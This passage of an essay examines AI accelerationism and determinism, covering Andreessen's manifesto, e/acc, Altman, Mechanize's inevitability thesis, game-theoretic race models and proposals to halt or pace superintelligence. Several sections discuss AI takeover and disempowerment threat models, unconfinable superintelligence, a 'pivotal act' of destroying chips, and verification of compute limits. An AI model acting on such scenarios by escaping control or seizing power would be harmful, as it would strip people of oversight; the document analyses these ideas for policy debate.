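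The charge about values fits much better. Andreessen calls his outlook "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagreed a day later in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto's text supports him. Andreessen's list of enemy ideas includes sustainability, social responsibility and tech ethics, and he thinks a universal basic income would turn people into zoo animals. He considers the planet badly underpopulated and would welcome 50 billion people or more. He also wants everyone to use a thousand times as much energy as Americans do now. If even today's eight billion people did that on Earth, the waste heat would equal more than half the sunlight the planet absorbs, and most of the planet would become unliveable. He may intend people to use much of that energy on other planets, but engineers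 still cannot determine whether this is a good goal.

Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that this is "a form of murder". Nordmann had already pointed out the same argument among enthusiasts for life extension. A regulator who delays a good drug does cause deaths, but so does one who approves a dangerous drug, and Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay. Calling delay murder also implies that a legislature that votes for it is committing a crime rather than exercising a right.

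Andreessen concedes that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away from people, but he argues that the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it. These are different freedoms, since a person can have more products to choose from and still have no say in what companies build. He illustrates equality with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and he extends the point to the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot. This is a clear example of what Carrico criticizes, consumption standing in for participation. The online publication Reboot answered the manifesto by calling for technological progress that serves an inclusive and democratic vision, which at least raises the question of who decides.

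### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter. A user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. In late 2023 *Forbes* identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, which many e/acc members regard as an opponent.

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with the origin of life. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with energy flowing through it can rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate that energy better. They say life emerged this way, and they present this physics as the basis for a philosophy of acceleration. Mother Jones lists the "thermodynamic will of the universe" among the movement's premises.

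England's hypothesis may be right, but physics contains no will and doesn't rank the ways of using energy. A forest fire dissipates energy very effectively, which doesn't make it desirable. A data centre obeys thermodynamics whether or not the government licenses it. The physics has no implications for AI policy without the added premise that people ought to help whatever dissipates the most energy, which is a strange value judgment.

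The phrase "techno-capital" has an awkward history for both Andreessen and e/acc. Andreessen takes it from Nick Land, a philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and lists Land among his "patron saints". Land thought of capitalism as an inhuman process that was using people to assemble itself, and wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "serves us". People have no reason to hurry the machine along if Land is right, and if Andreessen is right, they control it and can slow it down when they like.

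The argument from physics also leads to conclusions that suit investors. Jezos wrote that giving to charity is a waste because charities, unlike corporations, do not grow by themselves, and he recommended investing in inspiring start-ups. Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic", citing Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. That estimate is an average for a whole economy, and it doesn't show whether any particular invention is worth having or how the other 98 per cent is shared.

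### Altman's event horizon

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. With this metaphor, Altman treats the decision about superintelligence as already made, before most readers knew there was one.

The rest of Altman's essay is soothing. He predicts that people will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. Whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will grow rich so fast that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He expects people to get used to even the wonders, and says "we'll all get better stuff". In his account, the technology comes first and politics adapts to it afterwards. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply that thanks Altman for publishing his views, objects that he is trying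 to persuade people that all will be well when by default it won't.

This is the nearest thing in the accelerationist literature to the complacency Carrico describes, but Altman's essay also contains forecasts that could fail, such as systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as getting AI to pursue what people collectively want over the long term, before they make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of misaligned AI is social media feeds, which exploit people's short-term wishes to keep them scrolling. He wants users to have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on", and thinks the conversation about those bounds should start soon.

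Altman leaves society to decide how people may use superintelligence, but not whether his company should build it. He also names no body that could set the bounds. His event horizon metaphor has not held up well either, since pacing would make no sense past an event horizon, yet in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", as the news agency ANI reported.

### Fourteen texts by executives

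Famous essays may give a distorted picture of the industry. Héctor Pérez-Urbina chose texts more systematically for *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He identified 19 people with the power to direct AI, mostly chief executives, technology chiefs and venture capitalists. He then looked for blog posts, newspaper articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. He kept the seven people who had written the most and the most often, and took two texts from each. The 14 texts include Andreessen's manifesto but not "The Gentle Singularity", which appeared after he finished collecting.

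He then labelled individual sentences. Some labels marked trust in technology as the superior answer to social problems, and others marked a departure from it, such as a proposal to handle a risk by law. Each labelled sentence counted for one or two points, and he calculated the points per thousand words to adjust for length. Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six two-point sentences and four one-point sentences in favour of technology. They add up to 16 points, or 8 per thousand words. If two other sentences propose laws, at two points each, the opposing total is 4 points, or 2 per thousand words, and the essay's overall score is 8 minus 2, or 6. He also measured how one-sided a text was by dividing the smaller total by the sum of both. The result ranges from 0 for an entirely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly balanced one, and in this example it is 0.2.

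The executives differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were extreme in their praise of technology, while a 2023 statement by Amodei on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily towards criticism. An article in which Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI calls for legal and political controls as well as technical ones was also more critical. In ten of the 14 texts, the writer promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged risks but then managed or justified them in a way that favoured technology.

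Five of the seven authors became more favourable to technology over time. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, wrote in 2020 about why AI needs regulation. In 2025, at the time of a summit in Paris, he wrote that policy should address risks without holding back innovation. Pérez-Urbina warns that such a shift could reflect either the occasion or a change of mind, and two texts per author are too few to tell which.

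Pérez-Urbina's labels limit what the study can show about determinism. One label covers any sentence that presents technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so the count of ten texts does not distinguish writers who thought progress was inevitable from those who only thought it was important. Proposing a technical fix also adds two points to a text's score for determinism, so an engineer who recommends better monitoring is counted as a determinist. Pérez-Urbina states that Andreessen's manifesto acknowledges no concerns, but this overlooks its admission about machines and choice. The study is good evidence that AI's leaders disagree with one another, but weaker evidence that they share a belief in determinism.

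### The case for a fixed future

The founders of Mechanize do hold such a belief and argue for it openly. The company aims to automate the whole economy. Fortune reported that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, was leaving to start Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, and that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a captain steering a ship. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The three support their claim with two kinds of historical evidence.

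Several inventions have been made independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones, Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. In *Convergence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reasoned that if inventions converge as species do, replaying history would produce much the same sequence of inventions.

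The other is convergence between isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, tax collectors and a standing army, although their ancestors had been separated from those of Europeans for more than 10,000 years.

In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had wide paved roads. He adds that the Greeks made a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex for well over a thousand years. Mechanize's founders could answer that a cart is less useful without oxen or horses. They could then still hold that conditions shape technology, but they would have to concede that different conditions produce different technologies.

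Simultaneous invention shows mainly that no single inventor is indispensable. Bell and Gray had both been looking for ways to send several telegraph messages along one wire, because telegraph companies would pay for it. It doesn't follow that the telephone would have appeared if nobody had wanted to fund such work. Money also affected the jet engine. Whittle let his patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee and the British Air Ministry would not pay it, while von Ohain had an aircraft manufacturer behind him and flew first, in 1939. A delay of a year or two in jet engines makes little difference to the long-run history of technology, but it can matter in a war.

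### Cloning, germs and bombs

The founders of Mechanize accept that governments can hold back some technologies. They argue that this is easy when a substitute exists, as coal and gas did for nuclear power, and impossible when a technology gives its owners quick and overwhelming advantages. They cite the spread of nuclear weapons and the failure of Catholic monarchies to control printing. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years, as the software spread across the internet.

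Human cloning looks like an exception. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, but many countries have banned reproductive cloning of people, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Barnett and colleagues reply that a clone would take decades to bring anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. Their reply is a good one, because the United States has no federal ban and clinics there still have not rushed to offer cloning. The restraint evidently owes a lot to weak demand and a high risk of failure.

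Biological weapons are a harder case for both sides. Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed a convention that bans the development of such weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, yet the government did not admit to the programme until 1992. The American renunciation has lasted over half a century, so a great power can abandon a weapon even while a rival is cheating. But the United States already had nuclear weapons, which made biological weapons easier to give up.

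Mechanize's founders call nuclear weapons the true test, but the result is less favourable to them than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Dozens of other countries could build their own, but most have decided against it because allies protect them, inspectors watch their reactors and other governments would punish them. But no agreement prevented the first bomb or has since abolished nuclear weapons. The history suggests that politics can strongly influence how many countries have an irresistible technology, but has much less influence over whether it exists.

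Drago thinks the thesis is unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage. That would be true if they judged the advantage only afterwards. But they say in advance that AI offers one, so a lasting international halt would refute them.

They also concede that bans can delay a technology, which matters more than they seem to realise. A delay that gives people twenty more years in their trade, or twenty more years to write a safety law, is worth voting for.

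### Tools or replacements

Barnett and his colleagues call the choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them a false one. In their example, a vacuum cleaner makes a human cleaner faster, but someone still has to push it. A manufacturer of fully autonomous robots could send a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that helps them in almost every job.

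The example shows why robots would replace human cleaners if they were cheap, reliable, legal and taxed no more than the cleaners are. Legislators control whether robots are legal and how they are taxed, and can influence their price. MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* summarises the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's argument that deliberate decisions have always affected who gained and who lost from a technology.

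Drago's example is solar and wind power, which could not compete with coal for decades. Governments subsidized them until they could. He exaggerates when he writes that renewable sources produce close to half of all electricity, since the figure for 2024 was about a third, but he is right that coal now has a substitute because people paid to create one. It is uncertain whether anyone could do the same for AI that assists people, and Drago thinks the attempt would have to start while ordinary workers still have money to spend on it.

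### Recruiting for the inevitable

The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Drago says that a person who truly believed a cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. Marx thought revolution was a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already settled. Engineers are scarce, and Drago suspects that Mechanize needs them to believe that refusing to work there would change nothing.

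Mechanize's founders say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. Hastening it is consistent with believing it is inevitable, because the outcome may be certain while the date, the place and the winner remain open. Cohen gave a related reply for Marxists. Similarly, a mayor who knows that the state will build a bridge somewhere on the river can sensibly lobby for it to be built in her town this year.

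But if Mechanize's founders make this reply, they must accept blame for the harms of earlier automation as well as credit for the benefits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the company's work brings full automation forward by one month, and that the resulting cures would prevent a tenth of all deaths. About five million people die worldwide each month, so the company could claim to have saved half a million lives. It would also be responsible for a month of lost wages for everyone whose job disappeared sooner. And if a few dozen engineers can shift the date by a month, governments acting together could presumably shift it by years.

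Inevitability in this weaker sense also leaves most political questions open. *Human agency at stake*, a contribution to the same debate, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what curtails human agency. People who expect every job to be automated can still fight over who owns the robots. The researcher Jan Kulveit thinks the essay ignores a more basic point, that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent now but could become better at acting as one. Kulveit writes that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies.

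### If we stop, others will not

Most accelerationists who appeal to competition argue more simply that if one country or company stops, its rivals will carry on. Dafoe's account of competition makes this plausible, and game theory shows when it holds. In the illustrative payoffs below, two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff.

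| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The race to develop AI can be modeled as a game in which two governments, A and B, each choose to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. This prisoner's dilemma explains how two governments can sincerely regret a race and still continue it.

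If an agreement imposes a penalty of 2 on any country caught racing, and inspectors catch a racer with probability p, a racer loses 2p on average. Racing then yields 4 − 2p against a country that holds back and 1 − 2p against another racer, while holding back yields 3 and 0. Holding back is therefore the better choice whatever the other country does if p exceeds 0.5, meaning that inspectors are more likely than not to catch a racer. The outcome that looked inevitable resulted from payoffs that institutions can change.

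The size of the penalty matters as much as the odds of detection. In this game, a penalty of 10 would deter racers even if inspectors caught only slightly more than one in ten, while a penalty of 1 would never be enough. The argument about overwhelming advantages also applies here, because if a lone racer stood to gain 10 instead of 4, a penalty of 2 would not deter it even with perfect detection. Mechanize's founders in effect assume that the gain from racing will always exceed any penalty governments would be willing to impose.

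Racing alone might also gain a country less than it seems to. If Vinge was right that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined, a country that raced alone might expect a payoff of only 2. Each government would then do best to hold back if it expected the other to hold back, and to race if it expected the other to race. Officials who tell one another that the race cannot be stopped would therefore help make it unstoppable, because they would lead each government to expect the other to race.

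Countries also face this choice repeatedly. If each can see what the other did last year, and a single betrayal ends cooperation for good, each does better by holding back, even without a penalty, as long as next year's payoff counts for at least a third as much as this year's. Superintelligence may remove this incentive, because a country that won decisively would have no reason to fear retaliation.

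President Trump made his remark about not putting the brakes on AI in September 2026, within days of his government's announcement of a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. If China's leaders believe him, they should expect America to race, and in both versions of the game their best response is to race too. The remark shows that the government with the most leverage over AI companies was not seeking an agreement to slow them down that month, though it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

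The hardest part of enforcing limits on AI would be detecting a developer that kept racing. The largest AI systems need data centres that draw as much power as a city, and a handful of companies make the advanced chips and the machines that print them, so inspectors could count the chips and monitor the power stations. But a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves ordinary customers, and developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Besiroglu, Erdil and other researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years, and those would be much easier to hide.

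Governments have faced this problem of verification before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections to distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. The Soviet Union resisted such inspections for decades, but in a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles it agreed to let American inspectors onto its bases.

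## AI risk

The strongest supporters of having inspectors count chips and monitor power stations believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many of them learned the subject from Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky's early work, and came to expect that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence. Most of them planned around that expectation for about two decades, but recently a growing number have tried to stop or slow its development instead. The criticisms of Singularity futurism fit the earlier plans much better than they fit the recent campaigns.

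### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most careful statement of the old expectation that people will eventually build whatever can be built. In *Superintelligence*, he proposed that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", as long as efforts to develop science and technology do not effectively cease. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version that covers every capability the laws of physics allow. Bostrom limits his claim to "important basic" capabilities, so it does not imply that people will build every pointless device.

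The condition leaves less room for refusal than it seems to. It concerns science and technology as a whole, so a world that banned only AI research would still meet it, and the conjecture implies that the ban would eventually fail. The condition would not be met if humanity went extinct, or if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. But the conjecture sets no date, so a ban that lasted five hundred years would be consistent with it. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom asks people who doubt that humans will develop certain technologies whether they really mean never: "Not even in fifty years? Two hundred years? Ten thousand years?" Allowing more time makes his view more plausible but less informative to a legislature.

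Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, points out in a note to her essay that Bostrom did not conclude that policy is futile (Grace, *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, 2022). She cites his example of a policymaker who proposes to cut funding for a risky field, where scientists object that somebody will do the work anyway. Bostrom remarked that scientists hardly ever raise this objection to proposed increases in their funding, though it would apply equally well.

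### Building it first

Someone who fears superintelligence but considers it unavoidable may decide that careful people should build it before careless ones do. Grace tells the history of this idea as a comic dialogue. In it, some people propose to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, work on it for fifteen years, and give up. When others suggest trying to stop dangerous AI, they reply that it would be delusional to think so many people could be coordinated.

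Yudkowsky's institute began with a plan of this sort. As late as 2022, he wrote that the first group to control a powerful AI would need to use it for a "pivotal act" that prevented everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he did not offer as an actual plan, was destroying the world's advanced graphics chips.

The same reasoning helped create the companies now in the race. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. The two co-founded OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, which argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. According to Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, the claim that AI is coming anyway is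 still the usual answer to the question of whether anyone should build a technology that may kill everyone.

The charges of determinism and foreclosure both apply. The founders treated the arrival of AGI as settled and decided for themselves who should build it, which they thought was the only decision left. Each new company also gave the others more reason to hurry.

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, which might follow if one party won permanently. He writes that a singleton could end wars and arms races, but it would have no outside competitor to force it to reform, and new surveillance technology might make it immune to revolt. A democrat would have much the same fears about a successful pivotal act.

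### Emergency powers

Carrico criticises everyone who talks about existential risk, including people with no plan to build anything. In the text that the P2P Foundation reproduced, he likens their talk to "war-on-terror" rhetoric and says it benefits established powers at democracy's expense. He doesn't develop the comparison there, but it has some force. After the attacks of September 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney held that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Within seven weeks of the attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened surveillance powers. People who talk about existential risk can justify almost any measure in the same way, by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss.

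The part about established powers is weaker. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and a company can gain from describing its product as powerful enough to end the world. But if such warnings mainly served the industry, companies would have little reason to resist laws based on them, and they put heavy pressure on Governor Hochul to weaken New York's law.

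*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's book *Calamity Theory*, uses Arendt to make a more careful objection. People are always a danger to one another, so anyone who promises to remove that danger permanently is promising to abolish politics. Schuster and Woods trace genocidal thinking to attempts to remove it. Arendt's alternative was to build durable public institutions that reduce the danger without ending it. The objection therefore applies to a singleton that nobody can overthrow, but not to a treaty, which is the kind of institution Arendt favored.

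### Who defines a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp, who researched catastrophic risk themselves, made the democratic case in more detail in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call the study of global catastrophes vital, but argue that its methods are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase the harm. The problems they list include the dangers of the exceptional actions people take to prevent a catastrophe.

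"Democratising Risk" calls the dominant school of existential risk studies the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the sum of wellbeing in it. In this view, an existential catastrophe is the loss of an enormous quantity of future value, and extinction is only one way to lose it. Bostrom, for example, defines an existential disaster as anything that would end "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The political consequence, according to CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, is that any movement that held intelligence back from techno-utopian ends would itself count as an existential risk.

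Suppose humanity votes never to build superintelligence, and ten billion people at a time live good lives of eighty years for the next million years. That is about 10^14 lives, compared with the 10^58 that Bostrom thought a civilisation spread across the universe could simulate. If value is just the number of good lives, building superintelligence has a higher expected value than never building it, even if the chance of success is one in 10^43 and failure means extinction. Bostrom does not recommend this gamble, but by his definition an electorate could cause a catastrophe by refusing superintelligence forever, even if everyone lived well.

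The same ethics does not support haste. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The pressure for speed comes from people who hope to benefit personally. Grace reports encountering this motive among people who worry about AI. A later utopia would be just as good for future generations, but people alive today might die shortly before it arrived.

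In the 2024 version of the chapter, Cremer and Kemp argue that the techno-utopian approach does not represent the values of most people, though researchers in the field speak of humanity as a whole. They also find it undemocratic because it aligns with the interests of elites who contribute to the risk. A defender could reply that every small field attracts people with unusual values, and that longtermists who study extinction are no more sinister than animal lovers who become vets. This is a good reply about who may do research, but the comparison fails once the researchers' definition of risk guides decisions that bind everyone, because vets do not decide whether other people may keep animals.

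The complaint also matters less for extinction than for the rest of the definition. Human extinction is bad under almost any set of values, so people don't have to be transhumanists to want to prevent it. This supports one of Cremer and Kemp's remedies, which is to study how humanity might die out separately from what kind of future would be best, so that people who reject the utopia can still use the findings. They also want a wider range of disciplines and people in the field, and more democratic judgement about which risks to accept.

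When Cremer announced the paper on the effective altruists' forum, she also asked them to break up their large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and let members influence where the money goes. Those reforms might well improve the research. But effective altruists are a tiny part of the public, and even if they voted on every grant, the rest of the public would still have no say.

### Disempowerment without opponents

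Newer accounts of AI risk do not depend on a sudden takeover. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption that accumulate until society collapses. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), welcomes the attention to society but finds both scenarios still largely determinist, because feedback only makes things worse and people hardly fight back.

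Jedlička lists social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe a technology will do to them, even if they are wrong. People who lose their jobs may organise against people whose income depends on AI. An early choice can be hard to reverse, as when Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies with the Gauge Act of 1846. Governments with different institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, so Jedlička doubts the "global and permanent" loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues foresee.

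His examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 partly for limits on AI. The Luddites are a weak example, since the government sent in thousands of troops and the machines remained in use. The Swing rioters of 1830 support his case better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

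Kulveit and colleagues expect little resistance because AI would reduce people's leverage over the state. Rulers have long needed their subjects as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and subjects had some power because they could withhold those services. A state that got its labour, revenue and policing from AI would need them much less. Jedlička notes that the scenario relies on AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution. But he does not explain why the old mechanisms would survive the loss of this leverage, so his criticism is strongest for the years before people lose it.

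He also places his own idea, the "social singularity", in that period. This is the point at which people's responses to an expected technological singularity become powerful enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before any technical threshold is reached. A prediction of the Singularity could then defeat itself, as a flood warning does when it leads people to build a dam. It is hard to see how anyone could identify this point except in retrospect. Still, the idea counters the common assumption that claims of inevitability discourage action. Lawmakers may give up when they hear that superintelligence is coming, but other people may start to organise.

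### Grace's case against inevitability

Grace criticized determinism among people who fear AI, and did so more directly than most outside critics. She noticed that her colleagues were eager to work on designing a safe superintelligence, despite the enormous difficulty, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to think about it. She was unsure whether anyone should try to slow AI, though her tentative guess was yes.

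Grace argues from history that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and often holds back valuable ones. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists in the 1970s paused some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for them. Neglect can have the same effect as caution. Alexander Fleming saw mould kill bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

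Some of her examples don't support her case. She lists fracking, which France banned, but it made the United States the world's largest oil producer. Most of the others show delay rather than abandonment, but delay is what she wants. She thinks even a year or two would give researchers time to work and allow time for changes in public opinion and in whom governments are in conflict with.

Her other argument concerns the race. In the ordinary arms race she describes, each of two players can pay 1 unit to build a weapon, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is always the better choice. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everybody loses 10. The expected payoffs become:

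| | Other player refrains | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You refrain | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Now each player does best to copy the other, as in a race for a machine that nobody can confine.

The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. With Grace's numbers, building alone is worthwhile only if that chance is below 45 per cent, and building in response to a rival only if it is below 90 per cent. The machine learning researchers she cites gave a median estimate of only 5 to 10 per cent for AI destroying humanity, which would put the players back in an ordinary arms race. But Grace acknowledges that she made her numbers up, and in them extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at about 8 per cent, which is within the researchers' range. Two governments could therefore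 agree about the probability and still behave differently, because one considers losing to a rival worse than extinction.

Grace also objects to the word "we". When people say that "we" would lose a race by slowing down, they usually mean the United States or the AI safety community, without having decided to speak for either. If America would accept limits but fears that China would not, China could propose them. Her objection is close to Carrico's complaint about futurists who speak for everybody, and Grace applies it to her own side.

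She is less democratic about how to slow AI down. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, and she thinks ignorant regulators would be enough, since slowing AI takes little understanding. If the public delayed AI by accident, it would gain time without having decided anything.

### Calls for a halt

In 2022 Yudkowsky thought restraint was nearly hopeless. He wrote that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because powerful chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. Grace quotes the exception he allowed, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

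Yudkowsky now asks governments to create something close to that exception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence. They would put powerful chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best 2024 chips, and ban publishing research into more efficient AI. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, they would have other governments destroy the data centre.

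Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They are not fatalistic, though, because they think governments can prevent anyone from building it. They leave the decision to states, which can debate a treaty in public before ratifying it.

Carrico's comparison with the war on terror is more worrying here than for existential risk talk in general. A treaty that governments enforce by bombing depends on accurate intelligence about what is inside a building. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction it did not have. Limits on publishing research and owning computers would also restrict people who have no interest in superintelligence. Voters could accept these risks and restrictions if they believed the forecast, but they would need a way to check how officials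 used these powers and to take them back.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, who are unlikely to agree on what an ideal society would be.

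The second condition directly answers the democratic critics. Even if every expert agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, its developers would still need public support before building it. The burden of winning that support would shift from the companies' opponents to the companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that figures such as Bostrom and Max Tegmark consider AGI unavoidable and prefer expert-led governance to wider deliberation. Tegmark may have held those views once, but he is president of the institute that published the Statement.

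But "buy-in" is a vague word for consent. The Statement does not explain which public counts, whether a poll would be enough, or whether people could later withdraw their support. A company with a large advertising budget might produce buy-in without any public deliberation. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, but Americans are only about four per cent of the people a superintelligence would affect.

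### Who would set the pace

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it progresses, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. The heads of two leading companies had publicly treated the speed of AI as something people choose.

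However, the verb "pace" implies that superintelligence will eventually be built. Amodei's proposals would delay it and perhaps make it safer, but people who think nobody should build it would have no opportunity to reject it.

The proposals also give the decision to different people. Companies would choose whether to admit evaluators and, unless a law required access, could presumably remove them later. Evaluators can give voters and legislators information they would need about what a company is doing, but this gives nobody outside the company the power to stop it. If companies coordinated their speed, a few executives would set it for everyone. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers have no say in such agreements, so the companies would probably need government permission. In countries that hold elections, only the third step gives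 the main role to officials whom voters can remove.

A voluntary slowdown still has value for a democrat, because an extra year lets legislators hold hearings and pass a law while they still can. But people who depend on a company's restraint may benefit from it for years and still have no remedy if the company changes its mind or is sold.

### Does survival settle who decides?

Becker rejects both the hopes and the fears of the AI industry's futurists. In *More Everything Forever*, he argues that these futurists treat social problems as technical ones, and that visions of endless growth in space suit the billionaires who pay for them. He thinks technology cannot heal the world and that people have to do that themselves. He admits that he does not know what future he would offer instead.

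In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), Ćirković reviews Becker's book with open contempt. He mainly argues that no future, including one Becker would like, is possible unless humanity manages existential risks, because extinction "prevents any and all further choices". He concludes that the study of these risks is the foundation of all other thinking about the future, and that attacking it is senseless.

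He also accuses Becker of inconsistency for calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to prevent it. He is right about anyone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible, but someone who merely thinks it unlikely can consistently want precautions. Even someone who is certain can want to tax or regulate the companies for what they do while trying to build it.

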